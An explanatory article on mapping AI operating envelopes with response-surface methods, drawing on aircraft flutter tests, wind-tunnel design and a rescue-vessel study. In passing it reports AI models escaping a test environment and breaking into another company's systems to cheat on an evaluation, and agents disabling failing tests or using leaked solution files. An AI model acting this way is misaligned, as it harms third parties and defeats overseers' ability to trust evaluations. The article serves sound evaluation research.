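# Mapping an AI system's operating envelope with response-surface methods

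## Pass/fail evaluations and the idea of an operating envelope

An operating envelope is the set of conditions within which a system behaves acceptably. Test pilots establish one for an aircraft in terms of speed, altitude and load. For an artificial intelligence (AI) system, the conditions might be the length of a document, the number of instructions in a request or the tools available. *Safety Envelope Testing*, from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, describes how to test for such limits. The tester states the range of conditions the system is meant for, builds test cases that approach or pass the edges of that range, and measures how performance degrades. For example, a tester might run a driving system in steadily worse weather and light to find out when a human has to take over. The institute warns that testing takes a lot of resources when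 many conditions matter, and that the edges are hard to cover completely.

Most published evaluations of large AI models are simpler than envelope mapping, and the case for mapping an envelope depends on what they leave out.

### How a pass/fail evaluation works

A run is one attempt by the system at one task under one set of conditions. In a pass/fail evaluation, the tester fixes a set of tasks in advance, has the system attempt each task one or more times, and applies a scorer that marks every run as 1 (pass) or 0 (fail). The scorer may be an answer key, a program that checks whether code works, or a human or AI judge with a marking guide. If k of n runs pass, the pass rate is k/n.

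Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes several evaluations of this kind, all on a large language model from Google. For multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry, the company gave the model each question repeatedly, shuffled the answers so that a preference for one position would not distort the score, and reported the share of correct responses. It treats a low score as only an indirect sign of safety, because the questions test knowledge that is necessary for an attack but not sufficient.

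In the same document's cybersecurity results, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one version of the company's test, but none of the 13 in a newer version from start to finish. Its pass rate at nominally the same skill was therefore 92% on one version and zero on the other. These two counts don't show where between the two sets of tasks the model began to fail, or whether it failed because of the newer tasks' length, the number of steps or something else. The zero is also uncertain. If the 13 challenges were random draws from a larger pool, a model with a true success rate as high as 20% would still solve none of them about one time in 18.

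Averages over graded scores have a similar weakness. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a human-normalised average of 1.27 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. On one task, the newer model cut a training script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the human reference solution. The average still fell below the company's alert threshold. Basing that decision on an average makes sense if the risk depends on broad competence, but not if a single strong skill is enough to cause harm.

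### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Some evaluations end in a decision as well as a score. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets out Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To define one, the company traces the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifies the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the level when it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Version 3.1 also introduced lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.

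Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly before each critical level because a model could reach the critical level between two rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how near the critical level is and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards, such as monitoring, checks on who is using the model, and protection of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. If the model is far from the critical level, the plan may be simply to move the alert threshold. Once a model reaches the critical level, the company requires a safety case before releasing it externally. A safety case is a reasoned argument, which others can assess, that the risk has been reduced to an acceptable level.

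OpenAI has a comparable scheme. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, the company judged that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

Critical levels of this kind describe real-world consequences rather than pass rates. Google DeepMind's alert thresholds may draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, so concluding "critical level not reached" from "11 of 12 challenges" requires considerable judgement. The thresholds can also change. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The later Gemini 3 Pro did not, but by then Google DeepMind had recalibrated the threshold to reflect real-world harm more closely. A reader who sees only the two verdicts cannot tell whether the difference comes from the model,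 the new threshold or both.

Google DeepMind also assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the critical level. This holds only while capability rises slowly enough from one model to the next. When it rises faster, the company's framework allows for more frequent tests or earlier alerts.

### A small example: the document assistant

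Suppose a firm wants an AI assistant to answer questions about contracts. A user uploads a document and adds instructions, such as to quote the relevant clause or stay under 200 words. A run passes if the assistant follows every instruction and makes no error about the document.

The tester varies two conditions, called *factors*, in this case document length and number of instructions. Each value of a factor is a *level*. The *response* is what the tester measures in each run, here success or failure. Four levels of each factor make 16 combinations, and 100 runs at each combination make 1,600 runs. The pass rates below are invented for illustration.

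| Document length | 1 instruction | 3 instructions | 6 instructions | 10 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 pages | 99% | 99% | 98% | 96% |
| 20 pages | 99% | 98% | 96% | 91% |
| 50 pages | 98% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
| 100 pages | 97% | 91% | 75% | 42% |

The firm can tolerate one failure in 20, so the pass rate must be at least 95%. Ten of the 16 combinations meet that limit, and they roughly outline the assistant's operating envelope. The *boundary* is the line of settings at which the pass rate is exactly 95%, and it runs between the tested points. Straight-line interpolation puts it at about 60 pages for three instructions, 25 pages for six and 8 pages for ten. For a single instruction, it lies beyond the tested range of 100 pages, so these results can't be used to estimate it.

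As a pass/fail evaluation, the same 1,600 runs would yield one figure, 89.9%, which isn't an accurate estimate for a user with either a short letter or a long contract. The firm could also apply a different limit to the grid without repeating any runs. If it decided to accept one failure in ten, for example, 13 combinations would qualify.

Adding pages lowers the pass rate more when there are more instructions. Going from 5 pages to 100 lowers it by two percentage points with one instruction and by 54 points with ten. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another, the factors have an *interaction*. A tester who started from the easiest corner and changed one factor at a time would have seen a loss of two points from length and three from instructions. By adding the two losses, the tester would have predicted a pass rate of 94% at the hardest corner, where the rate in the grid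 is 42%.

The grid uses 100 runs for every combination, although some combinations need more and others need far fewer. When the assistant passes 96 of 100 runs, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 90% to 98%, so several of the combinations next to the boundary may be on the wrong side of it. At 100 pages and ten instructions, 20 runs would have been plenty to show that the assistant was failing.

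A *response surface* is a function, fitted to results like these, that predicts the response from the factor settings, including settings that nobody tested. George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced the method in 1951 as a way to find the best operating conditions for a process through a sequence of designed experiments. They proposed a second-degree polynomial, which for two factors is

y = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂ + b₁₁x₁² + b₂₂x₂²

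Here y is the response, x₁ and x₂ are the factor settings, and the b's are numbers the tester estimates from the data. The b₁₂ term represents the interaction between the two factors, and the squared terms let the surface curve.

The corners of the grid show what each part does. Rescale both factors so that the lowest level is −1 and the highest is +1, and leave out the squared terms. The four corner results then fix the remaining coefficients exactly:

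pass rate = 83.5 − 14x₁ − 14.5x₂ − 13x₁x₂

with x₁ for length and x₂ for instructions. The interaction coefficient is almost as large as the other two. At 50 pages and six instructions (x₁ ≈ −0.05, x₂ ≈ 0.11) the formula predicts 83%, while the grid shows 90%. A gap of that size suggests that the real surface is curved, which is the reason for the squared terms. Box and Wilson acknowledged that even the full polynomial was only an approximation; they chose it because it is easy to estimate when little is known about the process. They were also looking for the top of the hill, whereas someone mapping an envelope wants a contour line partway down the slope.

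### Where performance falls, and where it rises

The tester looks for the conditions in which the document assistant's performance falls. When testing for a dangerous capability, the tester instead looks for the conditions in which the system begins to succeed, because those are the worrying ones.

A *dangerous-capability evaluation* measures what a model can do when somebody tries to make it do harm, while a *behavioural evaluation* measures what the model tends to do. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from a Washington policy institute, shows why neither can replace the other by noting that a model may obediently help a malicious user and that a model may break rules in an effort to be helpful. Both problems can occur in a single run, as they did in July 2026 when OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into another company's systems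 to cheat on an evaluation. Developers now report on the two separately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), for example, has sections on capability levels and a separate assessment of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend.

The contract firm accepted a failure rate of up to 5%, but a 5% success rate at breaking into a well-defended network is alarming because an attacker can try again. If attempts are independent, 50 of them give a 92% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). A capability limit therefore has to account for how many attempts an attacker can make and whether the attacker can recognise a success.

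For behaviour, the limit is a frequency under the conditions the system meets in use. If an assistant deletes a file without permission in one run out of 10,000, a service that handles a million runs a day would have about 100 such deletions daily. That figure would change if users brought different kinds of work. Pushing the model hard to misbehave is a useful way to find out whether the behaviour is possible, but it does not show how common the behaviour is.

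Evaluators are right to push hard when testing for a capability. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, budget or further training. CSIS notes that performance varies substantially with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise. A successful run shows that the model can do the task under those conditions, but a failed run is much less conclusive because the model may be weak or may have been used poorly. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its framework that other people may put far more effort into eliciting a capability than the company put into testing for it, so its evaluations have to be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research itself, where it does not expect outsiders to try significantly harder than its own staff.

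But more effort does not always produce more capability. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on cybersecurity with its Deep Think mode, which spends extra computation on reasoning, the model did considerably worse than without it after accounting for the cost of the computation. Even with large amounts of computation, the model showed no sign of higher capability. It therefore makes sense to treat elicitation as a factor with its own levels, and to report any capability boundary with the level of effort at which the tester found it.

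Where the limit falls also depends on which response the tester chooses. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as people with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A limit based on written protocols would have placed the start of the danger earlier than one based on completed laboratory work.

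### The question in testable form

In planned tests, the tester chooses combinations of levels in advance to estimate each factor's effect and the interactions between factors. In adaptive tests, the tester chooses each new run based on the results so far. In the contract example, an adaptive tester would soon stop testing ten instructions on 100 pages and move the remaining runs towards the 95% line. The question is whether such tests can find where behaviour changes with fewer runs than a fixed test set, or give more useful answers with the same number.

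For a fair comparison, the tester uses the same system, limit and elicitation for both methods. To compare efficiency, the tester counts the runs each method needs to locate the boundary within a stated tolerance, such as five pages either way at six instructions. To compare usefulness, the tester gives each method the same number of runs and uses each set of results to predict the pass rate at settings neither method has tried, such as 30 pages and five instructions. The tester then runs the system at those settings to see which prediction was closer.

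If every task in a fixed test set is labelled with its length and number of instructions, an analyst can fit a surface to those results too. In a fair comparison, the newer methods have to beat that surface, not just the overall average. They could well fail to, because the behaviour may depend on a factor that nobody thought to vary, or may change so abruptly that a smooth surface misplaces the edge. Dangerous capabilities are also hard to map when every run fails, as happens far below the boundary. After 13 failures in 13 runs, an adaptive method has no indication of which way to move unless the tester also recorded how far each run got.

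## How flight and wind-tunnel testing map a machine's limits

Flight testers have to find the speed at which an aircraft becomes unstable without losing the aircraft. They therefore measure something that changes before a failure and use it to estimate how much room is left, rather than counting failures as a pass/fail evaluation does. Engineers call this process *envelope expansion*. They first predict the limit from computer models, wind-tunnel tests and ground vibration tests. The pilot then starts at a condition they expect to be safe and moves outward in small steps, which is called the *build-up approach*. After each step, the engineers compare the measurements with the prediction, and they stop if the two diverge or a safety margin runs out.

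### Expanding the envelope of the X-56A

*Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure on a small NASA research aircraft with very flexible wings. The team was looking for the limit set by *flutter*, a self-sustaining vibration that draws energy from the airflow. As the X-56A flies faster, the natural frequency at which its nose pitches up and down rises until it approaches the frequency at which the wings bend. The two motions then couple, and one of them loses *damping*, the tendency of an oscillation to die away. Flutter begins when the damping reaches zero.

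The team raised the airspeed in steps of 10 knots, then in steps of 5 knots once the aircraft was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed. At each new speed, it went through the same sequence:

1. It flicked the outer control surfaces by 1 to 1.5 degrees for a quarter of a second, and engineers on the ground estimated the damping from the aircraft's response. They continued only if the damping ratio was above 0.04.
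2. The pilot changed the flight path by up to 10 degrees, banked by up to 45 degrees, and judged how predictably the aircraft responded.
3. The team fed test signals into the control system to find out how much its strength and timing could change before the aircraft became unstable. The required margins were 3 decibels (about 40% more strength) and 30 degrees of phase. Engineers also estimated the margins at the next speed and retuned the control system if either set fell short.
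4. The team moved all five pairs of control surfaces at once, each with its own signal, and fitted a simple model of the aircraft's motion to the results.

The fitted model gave the frequency and damping of the two motions. Schaefer and colleagues combined these into a single stability margin that reaches zero at flutter, fitted a quadratic curve to the margin against airspeed, and extended the curve to zero to predict the flutter speed. The prediction was far off when they had data only from low speeds, but it was within 1 knot by the time the aircraft was 10 knots below flutter speed. Flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel on board and at 114 knots with the most fuel.

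A measurement error shifts the estimated limit more when that limit is further beyond the speeds tested. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the margin is 1.00 at 60 knots, 0.85 at 80 and 0.45 at 100. A second-degree curve through these points reaches zero at about 115 knots. If the reading at 100 knots were 0.02 too high, the estimate would rise to 116. If the team had flown no faster than 80 knots and had readings from the same curve at 60, 70 and 80, the same error in the last reading would raise the estimate to about 124.

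Other ways of predicting flutter from flight data are also unreliable at low speed and become more accurate as the aircraft nears the limit. One method that starts from a theoretical model errs on the safe side from the first flight, but it remains too cautious even close to the limit. Using both kinds gives testers a safe estimate early on and an accurate one later.

The X-56A team deliberately flew past the flutter limit, because the aircraft's control system could suppress the flutter. To see how the aircraft behaved without that help, the team froze the control surfaces in flight, at first for one oscillation and later for three or four. About 2 knots beyond the start of flutter, the third oscillation was approaching the test limits, and the team stopped raising the speed for that test. With the control system active, the team expanded the envelope to 120 knots. The aircraft's envelope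 is therefore larger with active control. An AI model may likewise have different envelopes with and without safeguards, so a tester has to say which one a result describes.

### How much data a wind-tunnel test needs

Airspeed was the main factor in the flutter tests, and fuel load moved the boundary by only 3 knots. Wind-tunnel tests usually have more factors. DeLoach, in *The Impact of Truth Surrogate Variance on Quality Assessment/Assurance*, notes that six factors at ten levels each make a million combinations. A productive test of a few weeks might yield 5,000 measurements, enough to cover 0.5% of those combinations. Wind-tunnel engineers conventionally change one factor at a time and take measurements until the budget is spent. Since the late 1990s, DeLoach and others at NASA's Langley Research Center have argued for fitting response surfaces instead, and for calculating beforehand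 how many measurements a surface needs.

DeLoach and Micol, in *Comparison of Resource Requirements for a Wind Tunnel Test*, derive the calculation:

n = p × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of measurements and p is the number of terms in the polynomial, a measure of the surface's complexity. A polynomial of degree d in k factors has (d + k)! / (d! k!) terms. The random error σ is the standard deviation of repeated measurements, and the tolerance δ is the smallest prediction error the tester would find unacceptable. The two z values depend on α, the tolerated risk of rejecting a good surface, and β, the tolerated risk of accepting a surface that is wrong by δ. The first error wastes some effort, but DeLoach and Micol consider the second far more serious. With both risks at 5%, the z values are 1.960 and 1.645.

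They propose setting the tolerance to the smallest difference between two measurements that a tester can reliably detect, about 2.83σ. The formula then reduces to 1.625 measurements per term. The first row of the table is their case, and the other rows change one condition at a time.

| Case | Terms | Measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors, fourth degree, tolerance 2.83σ, both risks 5% | 15 | 25 |
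| Second degree instead of fourth | 6 | 10 |
| Three factors instead of two | 35 | 57 |
| 1% risk of accepting a bad surface | 15 | 35 |
| Half the tolerance, or twice the random error | 15 | 98 |

Tolerance and random error have the largest effect on the number of measurements needed because the formula squares them. Lowering the risk of accepting a bad surface from 5% to 1% requires only ten more measurements.

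DeLoach and Micol applied the method to a missile model that Langley had tested conventionally in 2000. The main part of the original test measured 272 combinations of pitch and roll angle at each of two speeds and nine positions of the steering fins, for a total of 4,896 measurements. DeLoach and Micol split the pitch range in two, because the forces behaved differently above 9 degrees, and planned 25 measurements in each half. This reduced the 272 measurements to 50, and the total to 900. Each measurement takes 1.5 to 2.5 times as long in their experience, because the staff break up the order of the settings so that gradual drift in temperature or instruments doesn't look like the effect of a factor. Even at the slow end of that range, the whole test would take about half the time.

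Two advocates of the method estimated these savings without running the designed test. They simulated it by picking the measurements in the old data that were closest to the planned settings. The fitted surfaces mostly agreed with the rest of the old data, but around a roll angle of 135 degrees, the measured force was consistently lower than predicted. The original test was supposed to hold the pitch angle at 4 degrees, but the angle had drifted downward there. When they entered the true pitch angles, the prediction matched the measurements.

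Another disagreement near the same roll angle had no such explanation. Three measurements of the drag-like force along the missile's body seemed to form a sudden step, which a smooth polynomial could not follow. The readings may have been faulty, or the airflow may really have changed. DeLoach and Micol take this as a reason to check any surface at settings not used to fit it.

DeLoach suggests judging a surface by whether its predictions are within tolerance over a set share of the range of settings, such as 95%. That standard is sensible for estimating drag but too lenient for an operating envelope, because the remaining 5% may be where the system fails. In the contract assistant's grid of 16 combinations, a surface that was badly wrong only at the hardest corner would still be right for the other 15, or 94% of the grid.

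### A search-and-rescue vessel in simulation

Testing whether an autonomous system completes its mission is closer to an AI evaluation than measuring wind-tunnel forces, which vary on a continuous scale. *Detection of Detrimental Weak Emergent Behavior Considering Operational Factors* (Haugen, Kokkula and colleagues, 2025) studied an unmanned vessel from the Norwegian company Kongsberg that has to find a ship in distress. A run passes if the vessel detects the ship. The team used Kongsberg's simulator, which the company had calibrated against real operations.

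The team began with 12 factors, including wind, waves, visibility and the ship's distance from its reported position. Each had two levels, and the team ran 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations. Six factors appeared to matter. The regression accounted for 93% of the variation in the results, but this is weak evidence because, with 12 effects and a constant to estimate from 16 runs, purely random results would have given about 80% on average.

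In the next round, the team varied six factors describing the weather and the ship, each at five levels, and tested two camera settings. It used an *orthogonal array*, a compact set of runs in which every combination of levels for any two factors appears equally often. The vessel missed the ship in one of 25 runs with the low-resolution camera and in seven of 25 with the high-resolution camera. Under some conditions, the high-resolution version met its target only when the ship was within 2 kilometres of the reported position, while under others it did so out to 4 kilometres. A single maximum distance would therefore have been wrong for some conditions.

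The team then looked more closely at combinations where the company's experts were unsure of the outcome. Near one of these, with the low-resolution camera, one run in eight failed unexpectedly. To locate the failure, the team repeatedly halved the spacing between runs. All the runs passed when it shifted every factor by 0.16% of its range, but all of them failed when the shift was 0.08%. These failures lay inside an envelope that had seemed to cover every condition the vessel was designed for.

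Haugen and colleagues estimate a 0.8% to 1.6% chance of failure in the region they searched, which extended 10% of each factor's range to either side. They based that figure on the width of the failure pocket relative to the region along only one factor. If the pocket were equally narrow along all six factors, it would fill roughly a trillionth of the region, and eight runs would almost certainly have missed it. More likely, the failures form a thin sheet with the later runs on either side of it, or they come from a fault in the simulator.

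With the high-resolution camera, six of eight runs around another doubtful combination failed. In a test of all 64 combinations of the same levels, 40 failed. The failure rates were similar (75% and 63%), so the eight runs estimated the region's failure rate fairly well, though they could not identify most of the failing combinations. The full test also showed interactions among three or more factors, which the team had expected to be insignificant. The study took 259 runs in total, whereas testing every combination at each stage would have taken 52,315. Haugen and colleagues envisage using the method for systems that are not safety-critical, when resources are limited.

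### What carries over to language models

A fairly short list of physical quantities describes an aircraft's condition, so two flights at the same speed, altitude and fuel load are nearly the same test. For a language model, two 50-page contracts with six instructions each may be very different tests. Wind-tunnel tests have a mild form of this problem. In DeLoach and Micol's missile test, the tail fins spun freely and nobody recorded how fast, so they could not separate the effect of the spin from errors in their response surface. Most of a language model's input is similarly unmeasured. The tester can measure a few factors, such as length, and draw many different tasks at random for each setting. The resulting boundary is an average over that collection of tasks and may shift with a different collection.

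The lack of theory is a more serious gap. The X-56A team knew before the first flight which two motions would couple, so it knew what to measure as a warning. No comparable theory explains why a language model that handles 20 pages would fail at 50, and a 100% pass rate at shorter lengths does not show how close the limit is. A tester needs an empirical warning sign to use in place of damping, perhaps the number of small errors or the share of steps completed. Before relying on this measure, the tester should check that it worsens before failure on tasks where the boundary is already known. Testers can adopt unchanged the flight-test practice of writing down a prediction before each step and stopping when it proves wrong, because it needs no theory.

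Small steps are informative only if the response changes gradually. It did in the flutter tests, where damping fell over a range of speeds before it reached zero. The sudden step in the missile data and the pocket in the vessel's envelope show that physical systems don't always change gradually. There is less reason to expect language models to do so, since a change of wording that leaves every measured factor the same can change the answer. Repeated successes at the edge of a region are therefore weak evidence about its interior, and the tester should use some runs to test randomly chosen settings inside it.

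Most of the wind-tunnel savings disappear for the contract assistant because its random error is large relative to the tolerance. DeLoach and Micol could accept a tolerance almost three times the random error of one measurement. When the assistant's true pass rate is 95%, a single run has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points (√(0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 0.218), more than four times the tolerance of five points. With Box and Wilson's six-term polynomial and both risks at 5%, the formula gives 1,482 runs, nearly as many as the 1,600 in the full grid. The real requirement would be higher, because single runs vary more where the pass rate is closer to 50%.

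Fitting a surface makes better use of the runs than estimating each pass rate separately. At a pass rate near 95%, 100 runs at each of the 16 combinations give each separate rate a standard error of about 2.2 points. A six-term surface fitted to all 1,600 runs would have an average standard error of about 1.3 points, provided that the polynomial has the right shape. To also greatly reduce the number of runs, the tester needs either to measure a response with less random error than pass or fail or to concentrate the runs near the boundary.

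Aircraft also change from one version to the next. Before NASA flew its X-56A, Lockheed Martin had flown a nearly identical one successfully with stiff wings, then lost it on the first takeoff with flexible wings. The envelope from the earlier flights did not apply to the changed machine. With a new version of a language model, the tester can use the old map as a prediction and begin with settings on both sides of the old boundary. If the results disagree with the map, the map needs redoing. A company may also update a model in the middle of a test, a problem similar to the instrument drift that worries DeLoach. Repeating a few fixed settings at the start and end of the test would reveal large changes. The Langley staff made such repeats in the missile test because the centre's policy required them, but never analysed them.

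In one respect, language models are easier to test than aircraft. If the contract assistant fails on a 100-page document in a trial, nothing breaks, so the tester can start at the hardest corner of the envelope and work back. Haugen and colleagues took a similar approach in their simulator. The build-up approach is worth the effort when a run can do damage, as with an agent that can delete files or reach the internet. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models left their test environment. For such tests, the steps can be added permissions rather than increases in airspeed: the agent first only reads files, then changes copies, and gets network access last. The tester also needs a reliable way to stop a run that is going wrong, as the X-56A's control system did for that aircraft.

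Aviation is a less useful guide to deliberate misuse. A rescue vessel may never meet the one combination of wind and waves that would defeat it, because weather doesn't depend on the vessel's weaknesses. But an attacker can keep rephrasing a request to look for the few wordings that get past a language model's safeguards, so testers mapping the limits of those safeguards have to search for even small regions of failure.

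## Choosing the conditions to vary and the failure to measure

Before the first run, a tester has to settle what decision the map is for, which conditions to vary, how far to vary them, what to measure in each run and where the acceptable limit lies. The decision comes first because the other choices depend on it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to write down their purpose before choosing tasks, because the purpose affects which tasks they choose and how they score the results.

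Suppose a firm has a coding agent, a language model that reads, edits and runs software over many steps. The firm wants to know which bug reports it can give the agent without an engineer watching. The tester should therefore use the tools and budget that the firm will provide. To find out whether a criminal could use the same model to break into networks, the tester would need the strongest set-up the criminal could afford. To compare this year's model with next year's, the tester would keep the set-up fixed, even if it was weak.

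### Taking factors and ranges from the intended use

Makers of self-driving cars state the conditions of intended use in an *operational design domain* (ODD). The British Standards Institution's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed a driving system or feature. These may include the area, the time of day, the weather and the kind of road. ISO's international standard on ODDs (2023) arranges such conditions in a hierarchy that includes both static and changing ones. Each condition in an ODD is a candidate factor, and its stated limits give the tester a first range. For the contract assistant, the ODD might be English contracts of up to 100 pages with up to ten instructions.

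General-purpose AI models usually come without such a statement. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for approving "vehicles" in general. Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess a general model for every conceivable task, so developers and auditors should write an ODD for each application and assess that. Khlaaf's headings for an ODD are the application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as age or language, and the assets at stake. These headings help testers find hazards, but a tester who wants a map has to add measurable conditions such as input length.

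The tested range should extend beyond the ODD. BSI (2023) has a separate term, the *target operational domain*, for the real conditions a vehicle may meet, including any its engineers didn't plan for. If the firm promises to handle 100 pages but users upload 150, the tester should test lengths up to at least 150 pages. NIST's *How do you select and scale the process variables?*, from the US standards agency's engineering handbook, advises experimenters to be "bold, but not foolish" in choosing the lowest and highest levels, and to check for impossible combinations. For example, a 100-page contract won't fit within a limit of 20,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

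A list of separate ranges can hide an interaction. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) applies the ODD to AI agents by dividing it into physical, perceptual, contextual, governance and social conditions. It acknowledges that these may interact, but treats each as something a certifier can check independently. In the contract example, separate checks would allow both 100 pages and ten instructions, although the assistant failed more than half of its runs when the two were combined.

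The map can also give developers a reason to change the ODD. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* says that if developers cannot show that a vehicle is safe within the stated conditions, they may need to restrict those conditions further. They must also show that the vehicle detects when the conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state. A firm can enforce a page limit because software can count pages before the assistant starts, but a limit on ambiguity would be much harder to enforce.

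### Input, task, set-up and model version

*Input* factors describe the material a user supplies, including its length, language, ambiguity and noise, such as misspellings. *Task* factors describe the work, including its difficulty and whether the rules permit a solution. *Set-up* factors are choices about how to run the model: its tools, its prompt, the number of attempts and the token budget, which caps how much the model can read and write in a run. *Model version* is a separate factor, and the tester should record the provider with it because providers may serve the same model with a shorter maximum input or less precise weights.

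Length, token budget and number of attempts are numerical, so a fitted surface can predict the response between two tested levels. Token budgets range widely, so it makes sense to space their levels by a constant factor, such as 1 million, 10 million and 100 million tokens. Language, tools, prompt and model version are categories. No setting lies halfway between English and Japanese, so the tester has to estimate each language's effect from runs in that language.

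Noise and ambiguity are harder to set. A tester can ask for a heavily misspelled report, but has to measure the finished text to know how much noise it contains. Other quantities, such as the number of steps the agent took, exist only after the run. The number of steps belongs with the responses, because the firm couldn't use it to decide which bugs to hand over. Even if long runs fail more often, an agent may run long because it is already failing, so treating the number of steps as a cause could get the relation backwards.

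The tester can't control some conditions. JMP's *Factors in Designed Experiments*, a teaching page from a statistics software company, recommends listing them anyway and randomising over them. For the coding agent, that means drawing different bugs at random for each setting.

Whether a task has a permitted solution is easy to overlook as a condition to vary, because most test sets contain only solvable tasks. In real work, an agent may receive a bug that it cannot fix without changing a file it has no permission to touch, and it should then stop and say so. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes score well by disabling failing tests or finding solution files left in the test environment. Including tasks with no permitted solution shows how often the agent takes such shortcuts when it cannot pass honestly.

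### Why difficulty needs its own definition

Testers who want to plot success against difficulty often define difficulty by how often models fail. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) rates each task by the median share of runs in which the models solved it. This rating suits the paper's question of whether newer models gain most on tasks that are hard for other models. It would be a poor factor for an operating envelope, because a new bug has no rating until several models have tried to fix it.

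Using only the tested model's own results to label task difficulty is worse. Suppose the model solves each of 100 tasks half the time. After one run of each, the tester labels the 50 or so failures "hard" and the successes "easy". A plot of those runs shows 100% success on easy tasks and 0% on hard ones. On a second run, the model would solve about half of each group.

A better measure is one the tester can take before the model starts, such as the number of files the firm's engineers changed to fix the same bug, or the time a skilled person needs for the task. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares human time with the fewest tokens any agent had needed on each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks. The number of tokens rises roughly in proportion to human time, but individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and AISI calls human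 time an imperfect proxy for difficulty. Testers can also place tasks on a difficulty scale fitted to other models' results, as long as they leave out the tested model's results.

### What to measure in each run

Binary success is the simplest response and often the one that matters to the user, but it discards information. An error count distinguishes a contract summary with one wrong date from one with ten wrong clauses. A milestone count shows how far a run got. For example, in *The Last Ones*, one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, an agent has to work through a simulated network, and the scorer counts how many of 32 milestones it reaches.

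Milestones are most useful where complete success is rare. Suppose an agent has to pass 32 steps in order and has a 90% chance of passing each one. It will finish only 3% of its runs, so 20 runs could easily contain no success at all, but it will pass 8.7 steps on average. At 98% per step, it will finish 52% of its runs and pass 23 steps on average. As the agent improved, the average number of milestones would rise well before the pass rate moved far from zero. However, this calculation assumes that the steps are equally hard. If the last step needs a skill the agent lacks, the agent may reach 31 milestones every time and never finish.

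A count of errors or steps also treats all failures alike, whereas an agent that gives up does less damage than one that deletes customer data. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, propose giving each outcome a cost and calculating the expected loss:

L = p₁C₁ + p₂C₂ + … + pₖCₖ

Here p is the share of runs that end in a given outcome, and C is the cost of that outcome. The following invented figures are for the coding agent at one setting.

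| Outcome | Share of runs | Cost | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct fix | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| Gives up and says so | 6% | 1 | 0.06 |
| Faulty fix | 3.9% | 10 | 0.39 |
| Deletes customer data | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.00 |

The expected loss is 1.45, and more than two-thirds of it comes from an outcome that has a 74% chance of never appearing in 300 runs. Khlaaf similarly multiplies likelihood by severity, and treats estimating likelihood for AI systems as an open problem. The loss assigned to each outcome is also a matter of judgement. The tester should therefore keep the separate measurements as well as the combined figure, as NIST recommends for experiments in general.

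The scoring rule needs as much care. Garcia-Lorite and Merino asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to rate a borrower whose debt payments were 40% of income, which is medium risk under the rules in the prompt. When they also asked for an explanation, some answers began with "High risk" and then corrected themselves. Those answers count as wrong if only the first line is scored, but right if the whole answer is. McFadyen and colleagues found a similar effect when a model could submit several answers. They normally counted the best one, but counting only the first or the last lowered the solve rate on most test sets, especially a medical one on which models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

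### A study of graded changes to the question

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, varied the input in a planned way and compared the results with ordinary accuracy. The study began with 100 school maths problems and changed them in seven ways, which Golsefid calls families, each at five levels:

- rewording the problem
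- adding misspellings and other noise
- changing the layout
- inserting irrelevant sentences
- padding the problem with related but unnecessary material
- adding instructions that conflict with the task
- making the question unanswerable

A language model generated 5,673 candidate tests, of which 4,473 passed automatic checks. In the first six families, the correct answer had to stay the same. In the seventh, the correct response was to refuse or to point out the problem. Each of four models answered every admitted test once and every original problem three times, for 4,773 scored responses per model.

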